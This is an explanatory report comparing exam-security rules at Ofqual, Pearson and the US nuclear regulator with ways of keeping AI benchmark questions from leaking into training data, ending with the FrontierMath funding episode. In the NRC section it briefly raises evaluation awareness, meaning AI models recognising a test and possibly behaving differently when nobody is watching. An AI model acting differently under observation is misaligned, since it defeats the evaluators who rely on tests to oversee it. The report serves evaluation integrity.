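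The rest is advice that boards must consider but need not follow. For A levels and for GCSEs, which pupils take at about 16, Ofqual normally expects that no teacher of the course knows for certain what any particular exam contains. A board that does otherwise needs a "compelling justification". Some boards complained that this was effectively a requirement. Ofqual replied in its *Decisions on our rules and regulations for safeguards for the confidentiality* (2018) that a board might find another, equally robust method.

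Ofqual also expects some monitoring of high-stakes exams. An exam board can compare a class's results on the paper its teacher wrote with its results on the other papers, or read the scripts for unusual patterns. According to a literature review quoted in Ofqual's *Decisions on teacher involvement in the development of confidential assessment materials* (2018), such statistics cannot prove that anyone cheated. Ofqual kept the advice because monitoring might still deter or detect leaks.

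### What surplus questions achieve

The guidance includes a model arrangement for an exam with two papers. Each paper has six questions, of which pupils answer three. Three teachers write questions separately and never see one another's. A permanent employee of the board, advised by a recently retired teacher, then chooses the questions for each paper. The writers do not know which of their questions will appear or when.

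An exam board can limit what any one author knows by dividing the writing among several people and having them write more questions than the exam needs. A sole author who writes exactly 100 questions for a 100-question exam knows the whole exam. If ten authors instead write 40 questions each and the board draws 100 of the 400 at random, each author can expect 10 of their questions to appear, usually between 5 and 15. Each question has a one in four chance of being drawn, so authors cannot tell which of theirs will appear.

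The table shows how much a class gains on average when one writer leaks questions, assuming the class gets every leaked question right and would otherwise get 60% right.

| Arrangement | Items the writer knows | Expected number on the test | Gain if the class learns them all | Gain if the class has time for only ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One writer, 100 items written | 100 | 100 | 40 points | 4 points |
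| Ten writers, 100 items written | 10 | 10 | 4 points | 4 points |
| One writer, 400 items written | 400 | 100 | 40 points | 1 point |
| Ten writers, 400 items written | 40 | 10 | 4 points | 1 point |

Dividing the work among ten writers cuts the largest possible gain from 40 points to 4, with or without a surplus. The surplus helps only when the class cannot learn everything the writer knows. The teacher must then guess, or cover so many topics that the lessons resemble ordinary teaching.

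Meadows and Garrett's *Safeguarding the confidentiality of assessment materials & managing conflicts of interest*, from a workshop for exam boards, asks whether a 50% or a 25% chance of use would be unpredictable enough, and whether one person could safely write all the possible papers. The answer depends on how much pupils can memorise. If a teacher writes two papers of six essay questions each and the board picks one at random, the teacher's class can prepare for both by learning twelve essays, but the teacher could not drill the class on 400 short items.

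Letting pupils choose which questions to answer also weakens the protection. Suppose each teacher wrote two of the six questions on a paper in Ofqual's model exam. If one teacher leaked both, only a third of the paper would be exposed, but a pupil who had to answer just three questions could choose the two leaked ones and have prepared answers for two-thirds of the marks.

Smaller leaks are also harder to detect. If individual marks in a class of 20 have a standard deviation of 15 points, the class average has a standard error of about 3.4 points. A 40-point rise in the average would be obvious, but a 4-point rise could easily be due to chance or good teaching.

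### The price of the surplus

The bank of 400 needs 300 extra items before the first test, and someone has to check each one. After that, if the board retires the 100 items it uses each year, it has to write only 100 replacements, the same number it would have written without the bank. Exam boards likewise told Ofqual that most of the expense would come at the start. One spent an average of £2,950 on each paper, so three spare versions would cost it £8,850. Ofqual put the total for all the organisations it regulates at about £7 million at first and £1 million a year afterwards, including training and conflict records.

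An item with a one in four chance of being used each year waits on average until the fourth draw, and the board has to keep it secret until then. Michael O'Sullivan, chief executive of the exam board behind Pre-U, raised this problem with the Education Committee. He added that somebody, such as the chief examiner, has to see the chosen paper beforehand to prepare the marking. More unseen items also mean more errors that few people can notice. But the board has a replacement ready if a paper leaks.

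Random drawing makes scores less comparable too. If a candidate would get 60% of the whole bank right, the score on 100 randomly drawn items has a standard deviation of about 4 points across draws. Fixing the number of items per topic reduces this variation somewhat, and giving every candidate the same draw makes their scores easier to compare.

### The Pearson fine

Pearson, one of England's largest exam boards, had a policy of producing several versions of a paper if any senior examiner working on it was also a teacher, so that the examiners could not be certain which version pupils would sit. In summer 2023 it failed to follow this policy properly for six papers, in economics, music, combined science and biology. According to Ofqual's *Notice of Intention* (2025), Pearson produced no alternative versions for two of the papers. It did for the other four, but because of staff errors the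 senior examiners could have worked out which version it would use.

Pearson had commissioned the papers in early 2022, as exams resumed after the pandemic. Many of its staff were new, and some did not know that they had to check the whole senior team for conflicts and check again when roles changed. Pearson now checks for conflicts before changing a paper's senior examiners.

A separate failure concerned scoring. Pearson also ran a tutoring programme, and 195 of its examiners had not declared that they had tutored at schools whose scripts they then marked. Pearson already had records of who had tutored where, but had relied on the examiners' declarations. The problem came to light when one tutor replied to a newsletter. Other examiners re-marked all 7,244 affected answers before the results came out.

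Ofqual's *Notice of monetary penalty in respect of Pearson Education Limited* (2025) confirmed a £250,000 fine for the breaches, which Pearson had reported itself and admitted. Ofqual found no evidence of harm to pupils, though a small leak could have gone unnoticed. The case suggests that the rules can be enforced, but not that they reliably prevent breaches. The four papers with alternative versions are more worrying than the others, because Pearson had paid for the extra versions and lost their benefit when the version chosen for use could be identified.

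### Rules for professional certification

Organisations that certify people for an occupation face a similar conflict when they also sell training. The international standard for these organisations, ISO/IEC 17024, allows them to do both under certain conditions. The 2012 edition, as published by the American National Standards Institute, describes offering both within one legal entity as a threat to impartiality. The certifier must document how it removes or reduces the threat, and must show that "all processes performed by the certification body are independent of training". It also may not require candidates to take its own course if an equivalent exists elsewhere, or give the impression that taking the course helps a candidate to pass.

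Slides from IAS (2017), which accredits certifiers, add that certifiers must make sure staff "do not serve as an examiner of a specific candidate they have trained". This protects against favouritism in examining, but an item writer could still teach a review course and leave a colleague to examine the students. Only the broader demand for independence from training would rule that out. The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), replaced the 2012 text in March 2026 and keeps a clause on training. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), covers perceived threats to impartiality as well as actual ones.

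Ofqual is stricter about courses. Its conditions forbid exam boards from holding live training for teachers on a qualification if anyone present, even in the audience, has information about its exams that must be kept from teachers. A recorded talk is allowed if it discloses nothing confidential, because teachers can't ask the speaker questions that might lead to a careless answer.

Yet the same writer may teach the course to pupils all year. Some teachers Ofqual interviewed found this inconsistent, and one called teaching one's own exam "the bigger elephant in the room". The difference may be defensible because a hint at a training course could spread to many schools at once, and because the board can easily find another speaker but not easily replace a school's teacher. The US nuclear regulator goes further and bars people who have seen an operator examination from teaching those who will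 sit it.

### A bank of questions for AI models

AI benchmarks can have the same staffing problem. A chemist or programmer who can write questions that are hard for a leading model is also useful to a developer, as a writer of training problems or a marker of model answers. Barring everyone with such ties might leave too few good writers. Ofqual's arrangement could be adapted as follows:

1. The designer fixes a test outline, for example 20 topics with five items each.
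2. Ten specialists write 40 items each without seeing one another's work. They declare any work for a developer, and keep the declaration current for as long as the items are secret.
3. The custodian stores the 400 items, 20 on each topic.
4. Shortly before the test, someone who neither writes items nor trains models has a program draw five items from each topic.
5. Nobody tells the writers which items the program drew.

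The writers should spread their items across topics, because someone who writes all 20 items on a topic knows every question on it that could appear in the test. The last step also needs care, because a writer who saw a marking query or a published list of failed questions would learn which items the test had used, much as one of the English teachers was reminded by the mark scheme. Where a program does the marking, the draw can take place minutes before the run, and fewer people need to see the result than in a school exam.

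The declarations also make it possible to monitor for leaks. Suppose one writer has worked for the developer and wrote ten of the items on the test. If those items are of ordinary difficulty, a model with a true accuracy of 60% would get all ten right only about 6 times in 1,000. A perfect score on those ten and 60% on the rest would justify an investigation, but it would not prove a leak, since that writer's items might be easier.

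The surplus protects an AI benchmark less than it protects a school exam. A teacher who knows 40 possible questions may have time to drill pupils on only ten, and the class gains one point on average. A developer can train its model on all 40 and gain four points, as many as if the designer had commissioned no surplus. Having many writers still limits the damage, but only if they act separately. If three of the ten writers pass their questions to the same developer, the gain is 12 points.

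For a benchmark, the main benefit of surplus questions is therefore a supply of fresh tests. Pupils sit an exam once, but a developer comes back with new models and may have recorded every question it received. A bank of 400 questions provides four tests of 100 with no repeats. If one leaks early, another can replace it.

Random drawing also does not stop a developer from preparing for every topic at once. A teacher who cannot predict the exam questions has to teach the whole syllabus, which is what the exam board wants because the exam measures knowledge of the syllabus. But a developer that knows the 20 topics can train on similar problems for all of them. Truong and colleagues expect uncertainty to lead to broad preparation, yet that preparation only has to cover the listed topics.

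Whether that matters depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. Ofqual gives the example of a practical test for a licence, in which candidates know the tasks in advance. The test needs no extra secrecy, because someone who has practised all the tasks until they can do them has the competence the licence requires. A benchmark that covers every task a model will perform in use could be equally open. But if the benchmark's 20 topics represent a much larger field, such as software engineering, training on all 20 makes the score misleading, even if the custodian draws the items at random. Drilling a class on the 25 words of Popham's vocabulary test makes its scores misleading in the same way.

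## Reactor operator examinations: a regulator's manual and a trial of merged roles

A US nuclear power plant trains its own control room operators and may also write the examination they must pass to get a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which issues the licences, deals with this conflict by letting plant staff know what the examination will contain but barring those who know from teaching the people who will sit it. Ofqual instead keeps question writers unsure of what the examination will contain.

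The plant is in much the same position as an AI developer, because it trains the candidates and benefits when they pass. Until 1995 the NRC and its contractors wrote all the examinations. Plants then began writing their own as part of a trial, so the NRC has results from both arrangements.

### Who writes, approves, runs and marks

Reactor operators work the controls, and senior reactor operators direct them. Candidates for both licences take a multiple-choice written examination and an operating test. The operating test begins with a walkthrough, in which most candidates carry out 15 short tasks, mainly in the control room or a simulator. A crew of candidates then handles two or three simulated scenarios, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes.

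The federal regulation 10 CFR 55.40, whose official online text is eCFR's *§ 55.40 Implementation*, allows a plant to write both parts of the examination and to run and mark the written part. The plant must follow the NRC's manual, keep the examination secure and obtain NRC approval before using it. The NRC does all of this work if a plant prefers, and it can also take the work away from a plant, for example because it doubts the plant can keep the examination secure.

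The manual is the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, also called NUREG-1021. Under Revision 12, published in September 2021, the jobs fall to these bodies:

| Job | Written examination | Operating test |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing up the test outline | NRC, including at the request of a plant that writes the items | Plant or NRC |
| Writing the items | Plant or NRC | Plant or NRC |
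| Approving the examination | NRC | NRC |
| Running it | Plant or NRC | NRC |
| Marking it | Plant, with NRC review, or NRC | NRC |
| Deciding on the licence | NRC | NRC |

A plant can also write one part of the examination and leave the other to the NRC, according to the NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback*, a collection of answers to plants' questions. But the NRC rejected a proposal for plant staff and the NRC's chief examiner to write the questions together at a regional office, because it was concerned about independence and about who would be accountable for the quality of the result.

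Revision 12 is the latest on the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* web page, last updated in April 2025. The NRC still referred to it in answers to plants that September, and 10 CFR 55.40 was still in force in July 2026. The rules may soon change. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) listed the regulations on operators' licences among those under revision, and *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported in September that the NRC had proposed broad changes to reactor licensing and oversight.

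### The security chapter

The manual's security chapter, ES-1.3, starts from the broad definition of a compromised examination in the regulation 10 CFR 55.49. Any activity, intentional or not, compromises an examination if it affects the examination's "equitable and consistent administration", or would have done so had nobody caught it.

The NRC does not limit how many plant employees may see the examination, but each must have a need to see it and should see only the relevant part. For example, someone who writes simulator scenarios may not need to read the written questions. This restriction also helps plants, because an instructor who has seen only part of the examination may still teach other subjects in refresher classes that some candidates attend.

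Employees and contractors sign a security agreement before they learn any detail of the examination, even its outline. They promise not to knowingly disclose anything about it to unauthorised people, and not to instruct or evaluate the candidates or give them performance feedback until the examination is over. Afterwards they sign again to state that they kept both promises, and the NRC can penalise people who give it false information.

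The promise of secrecy covers only deliberate disclosure, but the ban on instruction also prevents the unconscious narrowing of lessons that worried Ofqual. The ban covers classroom teaching, simulator sessions, on-the-job training, coaching and marking quizzes. Even an experienced operator who has only checked the written examination for errors may not supervise a candidate's shift.

The ban has a few exceptions. Someone who has signed may operate the simulator during a training session if another person chose the content and the signer gives no feedback. Managers may still talk to candidates about non-technical matters such as classroom behaviour. Plants have complained that the ban forces them to employ too many instructors. The NRC replied that it was unlikely to change the policy unless the industry could address the agency's concerns about public confidence.

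The ban does not apply to an instructor who puts ten questions into the plant's item bank without knowing whether any fit the outline. If the instructor gives the same ten to the examination team and expects the team to use them, the NRC wants the instructor to sign the agreement. Ofqual's surplus questions follow the same logic.

### Keeping the content unpredictable

Candidates should not be able to predict what the examination will cover, or what it will leave out. Plant staff may explain its general structure, which the manual describes publicly, but they are not allowed to tell candidates how many tasks come straight from the item bank, or that one examination will not overlap with another. Ruling items out helps candidates because it leaves fewer to study. With 100 items drawn from a bank of 400, as in the earlier example, learning that none of last year's 100 will return raises each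 remaining item's chance of appearing from one in four to one in three.

Some plants let candidates study the item bank. These plants must keep new items out of the open bank until everyone has taken the examination, but the examination may include a limited number of old ones. In *Final Rule -- Requirements for Initial Operator Licensing Examinations*, Travers (1998), the NRC's executive director for operations, told the commissioners that one examiner objected to this and wanted to classify every question from an open bank as a test of memory, however much reasoning it was meant to require. Travers called the concern valid but rejected the change because plants would have had to write more hard questions, so the NRC knowingly accepted some teaching to the test.

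Plants also give a practice examination, called the audit examination, near the end of training to check that candidates are ready. The NRC gives four examples of how to stop it from revealing the real one:

1. Choose its topics by a random and systematic method like the one for the real examination.
2. Finish it before the NRC sends the outline of the real written examination.
3. Have separate teams write the two examinations.
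4. Certify that they have no questions in common.

The NRC allows some overlap between the two examinations if independent teams write them, but none if one team writes both. Independent teams may pick the same question by chance, but nobody at the plant can then tell candidates which practice questions will appear again.

Simulators can reveal the operating test even if nobody opens the examination file. When staff try out a scenario, the simulator may save the starting conditions and record the simulated plant's state as often as once a minute. Instructors often cannot erase these records, although later sessions may overwrite them. A menu may still list the equipment failures the writers chose. Saved groups of instrument readings can also show what the examiners intend to watch, and screens elsewhere in the building may display the whole session. The NRC leaves it to plants to find and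 secure these records because plant staff know their simulators better than NRC examiners do.

The NRC requires plants to lock up examination papers and number every copy, but it asks only for reasonable protection against accidental disclosure, not for defenses against hackers. That standard would be weak for an AI evaluation, where the candidate is a program that may be able to search the files.

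The NRC does not let plants reuse an operating test on a later day, even if the first candidates sign a confidentiality agreement. When it suspects a leak, it can change or cancel the examination, void results, or revoke a licence.

### Why the NRC draws up the outline

A plant can bias an examination through its choice of topics, even if every question is fair. Suppose candidates get 90% right on topics that their course emphasised and 70% on the others. If half the questions are on the emphasised topics, the average score is 80%, which is what the NRC expects a minimally qualified candidate to reach. If four-fifths are, the average rises to 86%.

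A plant that writes its own questions can therefore ask the NRC for an outline of the written examination up to 18 months in advance. The NRC selects the topics from a catalogue of the knowledge and abilities operators need, which is based on an industry-wide analysis of the job. Plant staff then write questions on those topics, since they know their own equipment and procedures best. The work can be divided this way because choosing a representative set of topics requires less knowledge of the individual plant than writing the questions does.

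During the trial, plants drew up the outlines themselves. Travers reported that one NRC examiner filed a formal dissent, arguing that the NRC should keep drawing them up to prevent bias. A review panel decided that clearer instructions on sampling topics would be enough. Plants' representatives had also asked to replace the NRC's catalogue with their own lists of tasks, but the NRC refused, partly because this would have made biased sampling easier. Under Revision 12, the NRC draws up the outline for the written examination, as the dissenting examiner wanted, but a plant that writes its own operating test still proposes the outline for that test.

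### The trial of plant-written examinations

The trial began because the NRC expected budget cuts and believed that plants' training programmes had improved. From October 1995 to June 1998, plants volunteered to write 102 examinations. They also ran and marked the written parts. NRC examiners reviewed each draft, ordered changes and gave the operating tests themselves.

Pass rates in the trial were slightly lower than in fiscal year 1995, the last year in which the NRC and its contractors wrote all the examinations. Among reactor operators, the pass rate fell from 94% to 93% on the written examination and from 98% to 96% on the operating test. Among senior operators, the written pass rate fell from 96% to 94%. All three trial figures were within the range for 1990 to 1994. Travers concluded that the plants' examinations, once the NRC had corrected them, were about as difficult as the NRC's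 own.

The drafts were less satisfactory. The average written examination needed about 10 to 20 changes. Contractors' drafts had often needed as many, so the number alone does not show that plants wrote worse questions. But in fiscal 1997 about 40% of the plants' examinations needed significant changes to meet the NRC's standards, and about 10% were late as a result.

Most of the changes replaced wrong answers that were too obviously wrong. Such answers can lift a candidate's score above the 80% needed to pass. Suppose a candidate knows the answers to 70% of the questions on a four-option multiple-choice exam and guesses the rest. The expected score is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.25, or 77.5%. If the candidate can rule out two wrong answers on every unknown question, the expected score rises to 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50, or 85%.

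The NRC had expected plants to write better examinations with practice. By the end of fiscal 1997, 17 plants had written more than one. Examination quality held steady or improved at about half of them and fell at the rest, which is roughly what one would expect if practice made no difference. A plant employee pointed out that each plant wrote an examination only once every 18 to 24 months, and NRC examiners added that a plant could use different writers each time.

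Travers considered four explanations for the poor drafts: unclear instructions, writers without enough skill, too little time or staff, and a preference for easy examinations. He could not say which mattered most. The NRC's chief examiners had found the instructions clear, which makes unclear instructions a less likely explanation.

There were also several security incidents in which plants left rooms or containers unlocked, failed to control who saw the examinations, or lost track of papers while printing and copying them. More employees had access to the examinations than under the old system, and for longer. The NRC accepted that undetected leaks might become more common.

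### What each side paid

Before the trial, the NRC spent about $3 million a year on contractors, who wrote and ran examinations and helped inspect plants' refresher training. By fiscal 1997, when plants wrote about three-quarters of the examinations, this spending had fallen to about $0.5 million. The NRC then stopped using contractors for almost everything except a separate test of basic reactor theory.

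The NRC's staff could also handle more examinations when plants wrote them. Preparing, running and documenting an examination took about two-thirds of a staff member's working year if the NRC wrote it, and about one-third if a plant did. With the 17 full-time posts in its budget, the NRC could write 25 to 30 examinations a year or review 50 to 55.

Writing the examinations saved some plants money and cost others more, especially when the NRC sent back a poor draft that they had to rewrite and pay to have reviewed again. One NRC examiner said plants took an average of 700 hours to write an examination, while the NRC's *Initial Licensed Operator Examination Requirements* (1999) put the reporting burden at 500 hours. The NRC also estimated that plants would need up to 100 hours to set up security procedures and about 10 hours a year to maintain them. Plants had already been paying for the NRC's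 work through fees, so some of the expense replaced an existing one.

Having plants write the examinations probably increased the total work. The NRC had estimated that it would spend about 370 hours on each plant-written examination, including the operating test. If that was the one-third of a working year in its later figures, the change saved the NRC about 370 hours per examination. The plant spent 500 to 700 hours to save the NRC that time, although plant staff may have cost less per hour.

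The NRC also lost contractors who had worked in all four of its regions and helped keep standards consistent. Some examiners feared that those who only reviewed questions would lose the skill of writing them and know less about each plant's procedures. The NRC still requires every regional office to write at least one examination a year.

### The examiners' objections

When the NRC proposed to require plants to write the examinations, seven of the 13 respondents opposed the rule, including three NRC examiners, a contract examiner and the State of Illinois. According to the NRC's summary, the opponents argued that plants could "teach the examination", test only what they had taught or avoid subjects their candidates found difficult.

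Two examiners reported that some plant staff had openly said they would write the easiest examination possible so that everyone would pass. One said training managers were in an impossible position because they looked like poor trainers if candidates failed, and the NRC criticised them if the examination was too easy. According to Travers, examiners also found plant staff reluctant to make changes that might make the examination harder. A few remarks cannot show how common deliberate bias was, but every plant had an incentive to write easy examinations.

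The industry argued that good questions require detailed knowledge of the plant. Its trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, said many NRC-written examinations had also needed correction after plants reviewed them. Travers agreed that plant authorship had this advantage. With plant staff verifying the technical facts, NRC examiners could spend more time checking whether wrong answers were plausible and whether questions required reasoning.

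The NRC accepted that the new arrangement reduced independence and could create a conflict of interest. To limit these risks, it relied on its right to correct or reject every examination, the ban on teaching, and a systematic choice of topics. It also amended 10 CFR 55.49, because plants seemed to think that the regulation covered only cheating. Under the amended version, a plant that deliberately makes an examination easier can face civil penalties, and so can the people involved.

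The final rule, which took effect in October 1999, made it optional for plants to write the examinations, mainly because the NRC had not shown that it could legally impose this new duty without a formal cost-benefit analysis. The NRC kept the right to approve every examination, and its examiners continued to run and mark the operating test.

The rule also relaxed a safeguard from the trial. At first, nobody who had played a substantial part in training the candidates could help write their examination. Later the NRC also barred instructors from writing questions on topics they had taught. In November 1998 Travers warned that removing the controls on authors could undermine the trial's conclusions, since plants had produced the results under those controls. Five months later the NRC adopted the arrangement the industry had requested. Under it, an instructor may teach the candidates for months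 and then write their examination, provided the instructor stops teaching them before starting to write it.

This prevents the instructor from using knowledge of the questions in class, but the instructor can still write questions that suit what the class has already learned. An outline from the NRC limits this by fixing the topics, though the instructor can still choose a detail within each topic that the class covered well.

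### How much the trial proves

Plants volunteered for the trial instead of being assigned at random. Those with larger training departments may have been more likely to volunteer, and their candidates may have differed from those elsewhere. The standard also changed during the trial. From February 1997 the NRC required at least half of the written questions to test comprehension or analysis, and some candidates could not finish in the four hours allowed. A comparison with 1995 therefore mixes the effects of new authors and a new standard.

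Comparing examinations from the same year avoids the second problem. In fiscal 1997, 89% of reactor operators passed the written examinations that plants wrote, while 96% passed those that the NRC wrote. If plants had made their examinations easier, we would expect their pass rate to be higher than the NRC's. But the NRC wrote only 13 examinations that year, and senior operators did pass the plants' examinations at a higher rate, 93% compared with 91%.

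Small differences in pass rates could easily be due to chance. If 500 candidates take an examination with a true pass rate of 94%, the standard error of the observed rate is about 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than a fall from 94% to 93%.

Pass rates also depend on both the difficulty of the questions and the preparation of the candidates, and can't be used to tell the two apart. If coaching raised scores by three points and more plausible wrong answers lowered them by three, the average would stay the same. The NRC could have looked for coaching by adding its own secret questions to each plant's examination. If candidates had done much better on the plant's questions than on equally difficult NRC questions, the NRC would have had a reason to investigate.

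More importantly, the trial compared NRC-written examinations with plant-written ones that the NRC had corrected before candidates took them, so it gives no support for letting plants write examinations without review. It does suggest that a reviewer with expertise and the power to reject a draft can keep an examination at roughly the right difficulty, even when the author wants the candidates to pass. But the reviewer cannot tell from a draft whether an instructor has revealed the questions.

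The trial provides little evidence on whether a test's designer should also run it. In fiscal 1996, 94% of reactor operators passed the operating tests that plants wrote and the NRC ran, the same rate as when the NRC did both. However, any benefit from separating the two jobs could have been cancelled out, because the plants that wrote the tests also trained the candidates.

The manual doesn't require the separation either. The NRC may write, run and mark an examination itself. Its examiners don't sign the security agreement because, the NRC explains, they rarely meet candidates outside the examination and so have little chance to reveal anything by accident. The manual does consistently keep people who know what is on the test from training the candidates who will take it.

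### Applying the rules to AI models

In an AI evaluation, the people who train the model correspond to the plant's instructors. The ban on teaching would have to last longer than at a plant, where it ends when the candidates have taken the examination. A developer may test new models on the same items for years, so anyone who has seen the items should not work on training models until the custodian retires those items.

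The manual also has no remedy for evaluation awareness. Candidates know they are taking a test, and the NRC only tells them to treat the simulator as the real plant. This works for measuring skill, because candidates have good reason to do their best. It would be less useful for finding out whether an operator follows the rules when nobody is watching, which is closer to what some AI evaluations are designed to measure.

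| NRC rule or practice | Counterpart in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Staff see only the parts of the examination they need | The custodian gives each person only the items needed for that person's job |
| Staff sign an agreement before and after | People with access promise to keep the items out of training, and later confirm that they did |
| Nobody who has seen the examination may teach the candidates | Nobody who has seen the items may choose training data, write practice tasks or select model versions |
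| Candidates cannot predict the content | The developer does not learn which topics or formats the next test will use |
| The practice examination is separate | The developer's own tests have different writers and share no items with the held-out set |
| Plants secure simulator files | The administrator secures logs, saved test environments and copies of prompts |
| The NRC draws up the written outline | An outside designer fixes the topics before the developer's staff write any items |
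| The NRC approves every examination | An outside reviewer can correct or reject the developer's items |
| NRC examiners run and mark the operating test | An outside administrator runs the model, and an outside scorer marks its answers |
| Plants do not reuse an operating test on a later day | The custodian supplies new items for each new model |
| Each NRC region writes at least one examination a year | Outside reviewers also write some tests themselves |
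| The NRC can take over a plant's examination | None if testing is voluntary, because the developer can refuse to take part |
| The NRC can revoke a licence after finding a leak | None if no licence depends on the test; the host can only withdraw the score |
| Candidates may not discuss the test with those still to take it | None needed if separate runs share no memory or messages |
| No rule against candidates recognising a test | None to borrow; AI evaluators need their own methods |

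## Keeping the questions secret

The custodian of a paper exam can lock it in a safe until the morning of the test, and candidates leave remembering a few questions at most. It is harder to keep questions from an AI developer, because most models run on their developers' computers. The administrator sends each question through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, and the developer's servers receive the full text. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that every API call gives the developer a chance to log the question, which may then end up in training data.

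The custodian can withhold the answers, which protects a test best while the test is hard. Without them, the developer has only the questions and its own model's attempts, but its staff can still study the format, write similar problems or work out the answers. If the model solves 2% of the questions, working out the answers means paying experts. If it solves 90%, the developer can run it several times on each question and take the most common answer, though by then the developer has little left to gain.

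The risk that test questions end up in training data grows with the number of companies that receive them. If each of ten companies has an independent 5% chance of letting the questions into its training data, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Running the same questions again on one company's servers adds less risk than sending them to a new company, because the first company could have recorded them all the first time.

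### Promises not to keep the questions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs ARC-AGI, a series of tests of unfamiliar puzzles. Before it sends unpublished tasks to a company's servers, ARC Prize requires a "zero data retention" agreement, in which the company promises not to store them. It calls these tasks "semi-private" because it accepts that some may leak anyway. A custodian ordinarily can't check that a company has deleted something, so it relies on the company's honesty and the competence of whoever maintains the logs.

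It also depends on the company continuing to offer such terms. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days to look for misuse, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic said that customers with access to these models could not have zero data retention, and that it might keep material for longer during a safety investigation. ARC Prize then declined to run its private tasks on one of the models, Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Epoch AI, a research group with its own unpublished mathematics test, did evaluate the model. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported scores of 87% and 88% on the test's two parts.

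Anthropic had a good reason to keep the data, since misuse is hard to investigate without records. But the conflict between keeping records and keeping questions secret is worst for tests of dangerous abilities. A question about making a pathogen looks like misuse, so it is more likely than a geometry problem to trigger an investigation and stay on file.

The companies have since looked for ways to monitor use without keeping the text themselves. OpenAI announced such a system in August 2026, and Anthropic dropped its retention requirement the next month, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The Stack reported that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had described a design in which the data sits on infrastructure the customer controls and Anthropic supplies automated monitoring. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos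 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* quotes Anthropic as promising the same privacy as zero retention. A custodian who relies on this arrangement still has to trust the monitoring software, which must read the questions.

### Using each question once

A custodian who does not trust any promise can assume that the developer keeps everything, and retire each question after one use. Scale AI, which sells training data and runs the private SEAL leaderboards, takes a less strict approach. According to Truong and colleagues, it blocks models that may have seen the prompts through an API. This protects the first result, but testing the developer's next model requires new questions.

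New questions also make progress harder to measure. If one model gets 60% on this year's questions and its successor gets 66% on next year's, the new questions may simply be easier. The custodian could include some old questions in both tests to compare their difficulty, but the developer may have recorded those. Trying both sets of questions on a group of people beforehand avoids this problem but lets more people see them.

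In some subjects, a custodian does not need to keep the questions secret. Epoch AI has published a set of 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026. A model trained only on text from before then cannot have memorised their solutions. Once someone solves a problem, Epoch can leave it out when comparing models trained later. The method needs a reliable way to check an answer that nobody knew beforehand, which most subjects lack.

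### Taking the model to the questions

The developer never needs to receive the questions if somebody else runs the model. NIST, the US standards institute, has long tested face recognition software this way. Its Face Recognition Vendor Test, as Truong and colleagues describe it, has five steps:

1. NIST assembles a large collection of face images and keeps it "sequestered", meaning that no vendor may see it.
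2. It publishes the protocol and the measures, such as how often a program wrongly matches two different people.
3. Any vendor may hand over its software.
4. NIST runs every program on the same images in the same environment.
5. It publishes the results, and often keeps the images secret afterwards.

The vendors get back error rates instead of images, so NIST can reuse the collection. They can still learn something by submitting many versions of their software, as on any leaderboard, and they can practice on similar photographs. They also have to trust NIST not to copy their software or pass it to a competitor. NIST sells no face recognition product, which makes it easier to trust than a commercial tester.

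A leading language model is harder to hand over, because its weights are among its developer's most valuable secrets. A neutral host would need expensive hardware and specialist software to run it, and security good enough to satisfy the developer.

Secure hardware offers a way to run the test without either side giving up its secrets. Google DeepMind's double-blind arrangement is of this kind. Such systems generally use a processor that keeps its working memory encrypted, even from the owner of the machine, and proceed as follows:

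1. The developer supplies encrypted weights and the evaluator supplies encrypted questions.
2. The processor produces a signed record of the exact program it has loaded.
3. Both sides check that this is the program they agreed on, and only then release the keys to their own material.
4. The model answers the questions inside the protected memory, and the program releases only what the two sides agreed, such as the answers to the evaluator alone.

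Both sides must now trust the chip's manufacturer and the agreed program, since a flaw in either could expose the questions. The developer may also control the building where the machine is kept, which gives it more ways to attack the hardware than a remote hacker has. Faults are also harder to diagnose. If a model does badly because of a formatting error, the developer's engineers can't find the error by reading the prompts.

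| Arrangement | What the developer receives | What the custodian must trust | What the developer must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Every question | That nobody will use the logs | Nothing unusual |
| Zero data retention | Every question, for a moment | That the developer deletes the text and keeps offering these terms | Less evidence of misuse |
| Items used once | Every question, but too late to affect that score | That new items are as hard as old ones | A different test for each model |
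| Neutral machines | Scores | The host's security | Giving the host its model |
| Secure hardware | Scores, or whatever both sides agreed | The chip and the agreed program | The same chip and program, and harder fault-finding |

### FrontierMath

None of these methods helps if the custodian has already promised the questions to a developer. That happened with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test. Epoch introduced it in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Models at the time solved at most 2% of them.

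On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that an agreement had prevented Epoch from revealing the funding until then. The contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use the problems. According to Fortune (2025), Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised after one of Epoch's contractors complained publicly that nobody had told the mathematicians about OpenAI's involvement.

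Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would receive the statements of those 50 problems but not the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

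Epoch said that a test of this quality takes substantial resources and that it had approached several potential funders. It accepted that it should have told contributors more. The agreement barred it from naming OpenAI but, by its own account, allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, which many of them never learned.

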